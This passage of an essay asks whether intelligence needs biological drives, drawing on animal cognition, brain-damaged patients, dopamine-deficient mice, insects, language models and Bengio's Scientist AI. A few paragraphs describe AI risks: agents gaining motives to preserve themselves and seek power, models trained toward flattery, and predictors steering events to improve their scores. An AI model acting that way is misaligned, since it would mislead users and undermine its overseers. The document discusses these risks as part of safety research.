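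These animals make a good case that several brain architectures can produce intelligence, because their brains differ greatly in structure. They don't give the survival view the same support, even though intelligence has evolved at least three times, each time in an animal with drives. The drives did not evolve separately each time. The common ancestor of birds, mammals and octopuses already had to find food, and so did all its descendants. Since none of these lineages lacked drives, we can't use them to learn what an animal would be like without any.

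In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), Barton and Barrett doubt that the animals have converged as much as people think. They argue that psychologists look in other species for abilities that people are known to have, such as planning and self-control, and then report that crows and apes have both evolved them. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but not whether people are like crows or octopuses. Complicated behaviour also need not come from a complicated mechanism. For example, New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later, but experts still disagree about whether the birds represent their future needs.

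Barton and Barrett would rather study thinking as part of how each kind of animal senses and moves. If they are right, a crow and a chimpanzee may have less in common than their test results suggest, which would weaken any claim that they share the same mental machinery. That difference matters less under a definition like McCarthy's, because a crow that gets the food with a well-chosen tool has achieved its goal, whatever mental process it used. Their argument also gives drives no special role, since an octopus's arms and eyes could shape its thinking just as much as its hunger does.

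### Language models as an example

A real case of intelligence without drives would be better than any comparison.

1. If intelligence requires biological drives, nothing without them is intelligent.
2. Large language models are intelligent.
3. Large language models have no biological drives.
4. So intelligence does not require biological drives.

This argument is valid. Sloman notes that a single case is enough to show that something can occur, although it may be hard to check that the case has been described correctly. The argument describes the models as intelligent and as lacking drives, and both descriptions need to be checked.

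Andrej Karpathy has done most to popularise the idea that language models are a different kind of mind. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responded to the interview in which Sutton offered the squirrel as a model for AI. Karpathy wrote that researchers who train language models are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he meant imperfect replicas of people, distilled from documents. He thought developers might gradually make the ghosts more like animals, but that the two might also stay permanently different, as planes are from birds.

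Two months later, in *The space of minds*, Karpathy attributed the difference mainly to the pressure that shapes each kind of mind. The hardware and the learning procedures also differ, but he considers the pressure more important because it determines where development leads in the long run. Animals evolved under pressure to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. This gave them fear, anger and disgust, along with drives for status and reproduction. Living in groups added pressure to understand others, form alliances and tell friends from enemies.

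Three other pressures shape a language model. Most of its training is imitating human text, which makes it what Karpathy calls a "shape shifter", able to write like almost anyone. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, so it tends to guess what the task is and how to get the reward. Finally, companies compare versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring people back. Karpathy writes that such a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user", and he thinks this selection favors flattery.

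A language model's tendency to please is a disposition, not a literal craving, so it isn't a drive in the sense used here. Hunger is a drive, and it grows when an animal goes without food and fades when it eats. The tendency to please is a fixed result of training. It doesn't grow stronger when the model goes without praise, and praise doesn't satisfy it. It signals no need of the model's own, though the company does need users.

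Karpathy does think survival puts more pressure on animals to develop general ability, because failure at any task can kill them. A language model can be brilliant at some things and fail at simple ones, such as counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". This unevenness is real, but the threat of death doesn't explain the difference very well. Animals can't count letters either, and they survive most of their failures. The variety of things an animal has to do pushes it towards general ability, and developers can give a model more variety without threatening it. The strawberry mistake can be explained more simply by the fact that a model receives text as tokens, which are often several letters long, so it doesn't see the individual letters as a reader does.

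In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Karpathy called pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text, "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that engineers can carry out. Patel objected that evolution hardly passes on knowledge. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must mainly pass on a way of learning. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the model picks up facts and also develops internal circuits that let it learn from whatever input it is given.

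Karpathy described an experiment that illustrates this second kind of learning. Researchers trained a network on pairs of numbers, x and y, that lay on a straight line. When they gave it several pairs and a new x, it worked out the matching y without any change to its weights. Some of its internal steps resembled gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. Karpathy would like to remove much of a model's factual knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If he is right, prediction can produce a general ability to learn, which in animals came from selection for survival.

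Karpathy told Patel in the same interview that AI agents were still "cognitively lacking". This is less true of later models, which makes it easier to defend the claim that models are intelligent. The stronger objection is that, as Karpathy says, the models are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from things that people made. The people who wrote their training text had been hungry, frightened and in love, and their drives influenced what they noticed and thought worth writing down. One could say that the models' intelligence comes from an intelligence that only creatures with drives could have produced.

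This objection limits what the example can prove. Language models cannot show that intelligence would have appeared in a world without biological drives. But the survival view says that an intelligent system needs drives rooted in its *own* continued existence, and the example still counts against that claim. A historian who has never gone hungry can learn from sailors' diaries what starvation does to a crew. If a model can learn about most subjects this way, it is enough that the people who produced its knowledge had drives, and the model needs none itself.

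However, a model that learns to imitate people from their writing may also imitate their drives. When it continues a story about a man who is afraid to die, it has to predict what the fear would make him say. So it may not be as clear an example of a mind without drives as it first appears.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build intelligence without agency because they think that would be safer, since almost any goal can give an agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power.

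On one account, agency combines three things, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is its preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is its knowledge and ability to reason. By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a system trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, because nothing in its training favours one state of the world over another.

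A weather forecaster shows how this works. Suppose that, given the evidence, the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. The forecaster reports a probability q, and scores log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it stays dry. Its expected score is

0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by giving the true probability. Now suppose that rainy days count double. The best report is then 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 82 per cent, and the forecaster leans towards rain. Bengio and colleagues count a lean of this sort as a preference, and the equal weighting as the absence of one.

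Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would favour short theories that fit the data. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. When several theories remain plausible, the system would average their predictions, which should keep it from being overconfident.

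Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains how the nonprofit hopes to keep human drives out of the system. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A man's plea for his life would then be a fact about him for the system to explain, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to write such pleas. LawZero thinks current training can produce "implicit agency", meaning goals nobody asked for, because a model either imitates human drives or learns to maximise approval.

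Rewarding accuracy can create a motive to influence events if a prediction affects what it predicts. In the weather example, the honest forecast has an expected score of about −0.61, using natural logarithms. If the forecaster could make it rain, it could predict rain with certainty and score 0, the best possible result. Forecasters can't control the weather, but a published forecast might well sway an election. LawZero's answer is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to make the world easier to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. LawZero says that the argument is not an absolute guarantee.

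Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as something researchers were building, so it can't yet serve as the real example that the argument from language models needs. A working version would be strong evidence against the survival view, because it would have no body to maintain and its training would give it no reason to care whether it continued to exist.

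A system that only answers questions would be less decisive evidence against the view that intelligence requires goals. Accurate prediction would count as its goal by the test Sutton took from Dennett, though Bengio uses "goal" more narrowly, to mean a preference about how the world turns out. Under McCarthy's definition, or Legg and Hutter's, such a system shows intelligence only when someone uses its answers to achieve something. Bengio and colleagues accept that many tasks people perform require agency.

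They also explain how easily someone could add it. A user could keep asking the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out each answer, and report the result. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that he now wants to build an agent in roughly this way, with safety guarantees. The predictor would supply the knowledge and reasoning. The agent would ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose on that basis.

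## What damaged motivation does to intelligence in people and mice

Brain damage occasionally separates people's reasoning from their goals, as Bengio plans to do in his agent. Their reasoning stays intact, but what moves them to act changes. If intelligence depended on motivation from moment to moment, it should fail when motivation does. Researchers can test this in these patients and in mice that cannot make one of the brain chemicals motivation relies on.

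### Patients who reason well and choose badly

A man known as Elliot, or patient EVR, lost much of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviews his case. He did as well as other people on laboratory tests of reasoning, and better on many of them. His attention, working memory and mental flexibility were normal, and he still knew how people are supposed to behave. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he kept choosing unsuitable friends, business partners and activities.

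Antonio Damasio and his colleagues in Iowa found that Elliot and similar patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotions. Damasio suspected that this was why they made bad decisions, and his explanation became known as the *somatic marker hypothesis*. It holds that when people consider an option, their bodies react to it based on how similar choices turned out before. A woman who thinks of lending money to a cousin who has cheated her might feel her stomach tighten and drop the idea without weighing the pros and cons. People then think carefully only about the options that feel promising. The reaction can be unconscious, and the brain can also simulate it without the body, in what Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.

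Without such reactions, Elliot would have to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every option. In an uncertain situation, he would either never reach a decision or choose something that other people would reject at once. He would be much like Dennett's overthinking robots.

Damasio thinks emotion is how the brain represents and regulates homeostatic changes in the body. If he is right, good decisions depend on the same processes that keep a person alive. He and Kingson Man later based their proposal for vulnerable machines on this idea.

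### The Iowa Gambling Task

Most of the experimental evidence for the hypothesis comes from a card game. Players borrow $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Players win money on every card, but some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
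|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on one card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, spread over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on one card | +$250 |

In the first study, from 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage like Elliot's kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never improved. Two years later the Iowa group measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, in seven patients and 12 healthy people. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money, but only the healthy players began to react before they chose a card, most strongly before choosing from a bad deck.

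Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues then asked what the players knew, in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They questioned ten healthy people and six patients after the first 20 cards and again after every ten. The healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50, and most of them could explain the game by about card 80. But before they reported any hunch, they had already started to favour the good decks and to sweat when about to choose from the bad ones. About three of the ten played well without ever working the game out, and three of the six patients worked it out but still played badly.

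The experiment became famous for the claim that people choose well before they know why, but that claim has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than the Iowa group's open questions had revealed. They gave those questions to 20 students and a detailed questionnaire to 20 others, who had to rate each deck and estimate what it paid on average. The open questions produced much the same results as before. With the detailed questionnaire, most players could identify one of the best decks, based on the cards they had seen, as early as card 20. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice, and the players' answers were more reliable than their choices. The sweating might therefore have resulted from what they knew rather than caused their good decisions.

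Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the hypothesis never depended on unconscious knowledge. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of the signals or the knowledge. That is a fair reply, and it means the most important evidence comes from the patients who understood the game but lost anyway.

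Maia and McClelland have a simpler explanation for those patients too. The bad decks look good at first, so a player has to give up a habit that has been paying well. Deck B, for example, pays $100 nine times in a row before the first loss of $1,250. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in this region learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, patients could say that it had changed but kept touching the wrong pattern. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the gambling decks so that the bad ones no longer began with a run of wins, and the patients did about as well as healthy people.

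If the patients lacked a general signal for good and bad options, they should have failed with the shuffled decks too. Bechara and colleagues say that the signal to stop a habit is itself emotional. But Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so the signal would not need to pass through the body. They claim only that none of the evidence requires the hypothesis, not that they have refuted it. The results with the shuffled decks make their explanation the more likely one.

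Heims and colleagues tested the role of the body more directly in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004). They studied people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age and destroys the nerves behind automatic reactions such as sweating. The patients did as well as healthy people on a gambling task, although they should have done badly if decisions depended on those reactions. They were also normal at recognising facial expressions and on tests of social understanding, and did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

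Damasio's "as-if" loop could explain this, because the patients' brains may have simulated reactions learned before they became ill. If so, good decisions need only a stored estimate of how an option is likely to turn out. Sutton's value function is such an estimate, and a chess program can have one without a body.

Jaeger could make better use of Elliot than Damasio does. Elliot passed intelligence tests, which are small worlds with definite questions and answers, but failed in the large world of ordinary life. Jaeger would expect this pattern in something that could calculate but had no sense of what mattered. The difficulty is that Elliot was as alive as anyone else. Patients like him also kept the desire to win, as far as anyone could tell from the game. They left a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner and more often. They had needs and goals, but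 seem to have lost a way of using past results to make the next choice. Emotion does not always help, either, since Bechara and colleagues mention tasks on which such patients make better decisions than healthy people.

### People who act only when prompted

Damage to the *basal ganglia*, structures deep in the brain that include the striatum, can take away much more of a person's motivation. People with *auto-activation deficit* hardly move, speak or begin anything on their own. They may seem depressed, but they report having no thoughts at all rather than sad ones, according to MDWiki's *Athymhormic syndrome* (another name for the condition). Yet they can carry out complicated physical and mental tasks for as long as someone keeps prompting them.

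Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, caused by poisoning or lack of oxygen. The patients showed inertia and loss of drive "with preservation of intellectual function". They had few or no problems with movement, so paralysis or stiffness doesn't explain the inertia. Some did act without prompting, but they repeated compulsive routines that could be quite elaborate. Brain scans of seven patients showed unusually low activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the damage itself appeared to be elsewhere. A loss of drive may therefore leave the parts of the brain used in reasoning undamaged but underactive.

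Many patients are less clear cases because they also have trouble planning or switching between tasks. *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* reports on a patient who had problems of this kind, as well as false memories, after strokes. It still describes a "sharp contrast" in the syndrome between what patients start themselves and what other people can get them to do. Doctors have found some patients with a severe loss of initiative but no trouble planning or switching tasks, and even a few are enough to show that reasoning can survive that loss.

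One might object that an intelligence test will miss what these people have lost, because the examiner chooses the question and asks for an answer, providing the initiative that the patient lacks. *Apathy symptoms modulate motivational decision making on the Iowa gambling task* (2012) notes that standard cognitive tests do not reliably detect apathy. A patient could get a normal score and then sit doing nothing for the rest of the day.

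The objection is correct, but it helps to show what the patients still have. An examiner's question doesn't give a patient the ability to answer it, so someone who solves an arithmetic problem when asked must have been able to solve it while sitting silently. In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004), Habib argued that motivation is a separate brain function, located between emotion and action. Patients who lose their initiative but keep their reasoning are good evidence for that.

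A patient with damaged motivation who answers a question has a goal for the moment, even though it came from someone else, and may still have some slight wish to cooperate. Such patients are therefore not evidence that intelligence can do without goals altogether. Their responses fit the goal view, and resemble the way a language model does nothing until it gets a prompt. They fit the survival view less well, because the question need not concern the patient's survival.

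### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps turn a need into action. Geneticists have bred mice whose brains cannot make it. The mice seem normal at birth, but after weaning they starve to death, even with tasty food beside them. A daily injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, keeps them alive. Because each dose wears off within hours, experimenters can test the mice with and without dopamine.

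Without dopamine the mice hardly move, so it is hard to tell whether they can learn. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, got around this by giving the mice caffeine, which makes them move and eat by a different chemical route. They then put the mice into a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The mice chose between the arms at random, although they ate all the food when they found it. The experimenters later gave the same mice L-dopa. On the first day of L-dopa, the mice preferred the arm with the food, so they must have learned where it was while they had no dopamine but not used that knowledge to look for it.

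*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) reports a different result from a second experiment. Mice had two levers, one of which delivered a food pellet and had flashing lights above it. Five mice received L-dopa and five received only caffeine. Over 12 daily sessions, the L-dopa group came to prefer the food lever and the caffeine group did not. When the caffeine group then received L-dopa, they did not immediately prefer the food lever, whereas the mice in the maze had preferred the correct arm at once. They learned over several days, perhaps a little faster than beginners, so they had not learned most of what they needed in the earlier sessions.

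The mice's own behaviour may explain the difference. Mice with dopamine reached the pellet within five seconds of pressing the lever, on average. Mice without it wandered around the box before they came across the food, and took longer as the days went by. They may have found the pellet too long after the press to connect the two. If so, the loss of motivation harmed their learning indirectly, because they did not get to the food soon enough to see that pressing the lever had produced it.

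*Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* instead attributes the starvation to a failure to learn how to seek food. The lever results fit that explanation, but the maze results are evidence against it as a general account. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that, three days after their last dose, the mice ate about as often as normal mice but much less overall, and that they have difficulty with hard pellets. Some of the starvation may therefore come from trouble with the act of eating. If so, these mice are a less pure case of lost motivation, but the evidence that they learned in the maze still stands.

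### Having an ability and using it

A sleeping chess player can still play chess, in the sense that she will be able to when someone wakes her up. The mice in the maze and the patients with auto-activation deficit had abilities in this sense but did not use them unprompted. Unlike them, Elliot started plenty of things by himself, but what he knew had too little influence on what he chose.

Whether we should call such people less intelligent depends on which definition we use. McCarthy's definition refers to an ability, so a patient who can reason when asked has kept a good deal of intelligence. Minai requires an agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf, and by that standard the same patient has lost most of it. If intelligence includes initiative, it obviously requires motivation, but a machine without motivation might still be able to prove a theorem or diagnose a disease when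 asked.

### Brains that developed with drives

These cases show what can remain of intelligence after motivation fails, but not that anyone could acquire it without motivation in the first place. Elliot had spent decades wanting things, and learning from whether he got them, before his tumour. The people with autonomic failure became ill in middle age, and Heims and colleagues suggest that this may have protected them, because their habits were already established. Even the mice without dopamine had regular doses of L-dopa, and the experimenters had trained those in the lever experiment to press for food while the drug was working.

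The nearest thing to a test of that is a study of two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) found that both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour, and were insensitive to the future consequences of their actions. So a person can apparently develop ordinary reasoning without the region that Damasio considers crucial for somatic markers. But these were only two people, and as babies they presumably still got hungry, cried for attention and reached for toys.

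A child with no drives would not feed, and might not look at faces or pick anything up. Even if doctors kept the child alive, the child might learn very little, for the same reason that the mice did not learn about the lever. A machine would not necessarily have this problem, since engineers can give it experience without it having to seek any.

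## What insects show about drives and flexible behaviour

An insect has to seek out its experience, as a child does, but its brain is tiny. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, according to The Conversation's *Why do we want what we like?*, and a fruit fly has fewer still. Researchers can measure the chemistry of a bee's brain at a chosen point in a foraging trip, or switch off a particular group of cells in a fly and see what it stops doing. If insects have some intelligence, this makes them good subjects for studying whether it is linked to drives.

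### Rolling a ball and opening a box

Biologists used to credit the cleverness of bees and ants mainly to the colony, and assumed that each insect had only a few behaviours. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) tested individual bumblebees on a task that bees don't face in ordinary foraging. A bee had to move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water from the experimenters. All the bees already knew where the ball had to go.

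The Los Angeles Times article *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) describes the main test. Three yellow balls lay at different distances from the centre of a platform. The experimenters had glued down the nearer two, so a trained bee could move only the farthest. Some bees watched the trained bee move that ball to the centre. Others saw the ball slide there, pulled by a magnet under the platform. A third group saw no demonstration and found the ball already at the centre, with the sugar water available. Each bee then tried to move a ball to the centre with all three loose. Bees that had watched another bee succeeded in 99 per cent of trials and took 47 seconds on average. Those that had seen the magnet demonstration succeeded in 78 per cent and averaged 84 seconds, and those with no demonstration succeeded in 34 per cent and averaged about 96 seconds.

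The bees did more than copy what they had seen. They had only seen the farthest ball move, but most rolled the nearest one, even though the experimenters had swapped it for a black ball. Reaching the same goal by a shorter route counts as intelligence, on a small scale, under McCarthy's definition.

Only ten bees had watched the expert, and moving a ball may be more familiar to bees than it looks. In Milius (2017), *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson points out that bees drag nesting material around while walking backwards, as they did with the ball, and sometimes remove fat, almost ball-shaped grubs from the nest in a similar way.

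Later experiments also suggest caution about what bees understand. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) trained bees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour, then tested them with a new colour. Bees trained on blue and yellow did very well, but those trained on other pairs of colours did no better than chance or failed. An experimenter who had used only those other pairs would have concluded that bees cannot learn the idea of "same colour". In *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020) found that bees first learned to choose the larger (or the smaller) of two shapes, but with long training switched to the cruder rule of repeating a choice that was rewarded and changing after one that wasn't. Their scores rose throughout,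 so the switch could not have been detected from the scores alone. A 2025 review, *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, counts the same result as evidence of flexibility, since the bees changed strategy on their own. Both readings seem fair, because using a simple rule that works is often intelligent.

The hardest puzzle so far comes from Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Pushing a red tab turned the lid of a box and uncovered a drop of sugar water, but a blue tab blocked the red one. A bee had to push the blue tab first, and that first step earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours spread over 12 days and the third for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened a box. In an earlier study, bumblebees foraged for about eight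 days on average, so few wild bees would have as long to practise.

Bridges and her colleagues then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones, and five of the 15 learned to open the box. All five had watched a bee that squeezed between the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned to open it. The experimenters think the squeeze brought the first step close enough to the sugar for an observer to connect the two. The mice without dopamine may have failed at the lever for a similar reason.

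The whole experiment depended on a drive, the bees' appetite, and the training of the demonstrators shows this more clearly than the test itself. Bees readily learned to push the red tab, but when it was blocked they pushed at it repeatedly and then gave up without touching the blue one. The experimenters had to put extra sugar under the blue tab, then withdraw it gradually while increasing the final reward, and they often had to coax reluctant bees back with boxes that were already open. They also chose the keenest foragers as observers and gave them an open box after each session to keep them interested.

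### Wanting and liking

Berridge's account of hunger depends on a distinction between liking and wanting. *Liking* is the pleasure an animal gets from consuming a reward, and *wanting* is the motivation to get it. In mammals the two rely on different brain systems, and dopamine matters most for wanting.

For a long time, dopamine in bees seemed to be involved in learning about punishment rather than reward. Blocking it impaired their ability to learn that a smell predicts an electric shock, while a related chemical, octopamine, could replace sugar as a reward in learning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling*, proposed that bees have a wanting system like that of mammals. They measured dopamine in the brains of foragers at different stages of a trip. According to *Des butineuses mobilisées à la dopamine* (2022),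 a press release from the French research agency CNRS, dopamine was high when a bee left the hive for a food source it knew, before the food was in sight. It fell when the bee fed, then rose again back in the hive when the bee performed the waggle dance, which signals the direction and distance of the food to other bees.

The rise during the dance is the most interesting, because a dancing bee is not about to eat. Huang and colleagues think that the bee remembers the food as it dances, and that the memory makes it want the food again.

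*When the society dictates food search* (Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues, 2024), a review that shares two authors with the original experiment, reports that drugs blocking dopamine reduced foraging. Starving a bee raised its dopamine levels. Giving extra dopamine to partly fed bees made them respond to sugar again and improved their learning and memory.

Seven other specialists, Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023), called the claim exciting in *Comment on "Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling"*, but wrote that they had concerns that needed to be resolved before it could gain broad acceptance. Su and Giurfa (2023), who had both worked on the experiment, replied in *Response to comment on Food Wanting is Mediated by Transient Activation*. They wrote that the critics concentrated on the method for measuring dopamine and also offered other explanations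 of the data. They answered the objections and granted that some technical points might have been unclear.

The measurement is difficult because an insect's brain contains very little dopamine. It seems unlikely that dopamine simply accompanies movement, since bees flying home had low levels and they fly as hard as bees going out. A later experiment, also described by Carvalho da Silva and colleagues, supports the same conclusion as the first. Bees that met predatory hornets at a feeder foraged less and gave "stop signals" to bees dancing for that feeder. The signallers had less dopamine than usual, and so did the bees that received the signals without ever meeting a hornet. I think bees probably have a dopamine-based wanting system, but the question isn't settled.

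### Eating from need and eating for sweetness

In *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila*, Weaver, Raju and colleagues (2023) used genetic methods available in fruit flies but not yet in bees to separate eating that meets a need from eating that does not.

Flies chose between two foods. In one version of the experiment, these were a weak sugar solution (2 per cent) and a mixture of yeast and a little sugar. Yeast provides protein, and starved flies turned to it more often, so visits to the yeast served as a measure of need. In the other version, the sugar solution was ten times as strong. Fully fed flies visited the strong solution no more often than the weak one, but they fed for longer each time. In a separate measurement, they drank twice as much of the strong solution as of the weak one, and so took in roughly twenty times as much sugar.

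To test whether the flies were responding to sweetness or calories, the experimenters kept the sugar at 2 per cent and added arabinose, which tastes sweet to flies but gives them no energy. The flies fed for as long as they had on strong sugar. When the experimenters added sorbitol instead, which provides energy but isn't sweet, feeding times did not increase.

To find the cells responsible, the researchers then bred flies in which green light silences a chosen group of neurons. When they silenced one part of the *mushroom body*, a region of the insect brain involved in learning and motivation, fed flies no longer lingered over the sweeter food, though their interest in yeast did not change. Silencing a cluster of dopamine neurons that connects to the mushroom body also stopped the lingering. But flies with the silenced mushroom-body cells lingered again after 24 hours without food, so hunger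 must be able to produce the same behaviour through other cells.

Weaver and colleagues call the two states homeostatic and hedonic hunger. "Hedonic" implies pleasure, but a long sip could reflect wanting as easily as liking. The states are also not fully independent. Flies that visited the yeast more also tended to take longer sips of sugar, although the relationship was loose.

Well-fed flies will also go to food. Landayan, Feldman and Wolf (2018), in *Satiation state-dependent dopaminergic control of foraging in Drosophila*, put flies in an open arena with food in the middle and counted how many settled on it. Blocking one set of dopamine neurons reduced the number among fed flies but not hungry ones. Blocking another set, the cluster that Weaver and colleagues later silenced, reduced the number among hungry flies but not fed ones. In the later experiment, however, that cluster mattered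 in fed flies. One group counted flies on the food and the other timed their sips, which may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

If a drive signals a need, a fed fly's taste for sweetness is not strictly a drive. The fly at the arabinose keeps eating because the sugar is sweet, and it gains nothing now or later, since this sugar lacks the energy that usually comes with sweetness. A defender of the survival view could rightly say that flies like sweet things because sweet things fed their ancestors, and that a fly does well to eat while it can, since it may find nothing tomorrow. But the taste can also work against the fly's survival, as flies on a high-sugar diet overeat and become obese. An engineer who wanted a machine to behave like a fed fly would have to copy the taste but could leave out the need.

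### Food for the colony

A honeybee forager collects nectar mainly because the colony needs food, and it hands over most of what it collects when it returns to the hive. Many animals feed their young, but as Carvalho da Silva and colleagues point out, foragers are not the parents of the larvae they provide for.

The forager's body fits this role. Before a worker begins to forage, she loses most of her fat stores. In flies, insulin rises after a meal and suppresses the search for food, but in honeybees, insulin-like hormones rise as workers become foragers. A tachykinin-related peptide reduces appetite according to the bee's job. Foragers injected with it responded less to sugar, while injected nurse bees, which look after the brood, responded less to larvae but just as much as before to sugar.

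Foragers do get hungry themselves, and Huang and colleagues found that starving a bee raised its dopamine too. So honeybees do have a survival drive, but much of the motivation behind their clever behaviour, such as learning which flowers provide food, concerns the needs of other bees.

In some ways a bee colony is like a single organism, with foragers roughly as its hands, because workers rarely reproduce and their genes survive through the queen's offspring. But unlike a hand, a forager learns. It remembers where a feeder is, and sometimes has to choose between that memory and a dance advertising an unknown source. In one experiment, bees that had drunk octopamine in their sugar water went back to the feeder they knew, while those that had drunk dopamine paid more attention to the dances. If the colony has the need and the individual bee does the thinking, then intelligence can serve a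 need that belongs to something else.

Honeybees have evolved to be motivated by the needs of others, much as Yoshida and Man designed their simulated agents to be. This evidence from honeybees fits the goal view better than the survival view, but it cannot decide between them because every honeybee is also alive and mortal.

### Rolling balls for no reward

After the 2017 ball-rolling experiment, the psychologist Bennett Galef said he would like to know how untrained bees react to a ball. The experimenters had left balls in the tunnel from the nest to the food between tests, and had already noticed that bees often climbed onto them and rolled them, although there was room to walk past.

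In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bees a clear path from the nest to unlimited sugar water and pollen. Nine loose balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls were stuck to the floor on the other. The bees could go where they liked for three hours a day over 18 days, and they rolled balls 910 times. One bee rolled balls 117 times, and 37 of the 45 came back to the balls on at least one more day after they had found the food. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often, but afterwards they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the other 952 times.

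The experimenters considered several ordinary explanations for the ball rolling. The bees never probed the balls with their tongues, as they would if looking for nectar. They rolled the balls in all directions, including onto the path, so they were not tidying up. Males showed no signs of mistaking the balls for mates. They rolled balls 330 times, while the experimenters saw only 16 mating attempts, all with actual females. Rolling was most common in young bees and declined as the females took up regular foraging. In a second experiment, 11 of 13 young bees rolled balls, compared with 14 of 33 older ones, which confirmed that age mattered and not just the novelty of the balls.

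A third experiment is the most relevant to intelligence. To reach their food, 42 bees had to walk through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow. For half the bees, the chamber contained balls only when it was blue, and for the other half only when it was yellow. After two days, each bee chose between a blue chamber and a yellow one, both empty. The bees generally preferred yellow, but their choices shifted towards the colour that had gone with the balls. Chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in forty.

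The food lay beyond both chambers, so it gave the bees no reason to prefer either colour. They had learned to associate a colour with the balls without a reward that met any bodily need. However, the other chamber was empty, so the bees might have preferred a chamber with objects in it whether or not the objects moved. The first experiment partly addresses this problem, because the bees in it favoured loose balls over fixed ones.

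Ball rolling looks intrinsically motivated, and it may prepare bees for later tasks, as opening empty boxes prepared Singh's simulated learners. Bees get faster at handling flowers with practice, and Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that they may benefit from handling other objects first. If they are right, play helps bees survive in the long run, but the young bee's immediate reward is the rolling itself rather than food.

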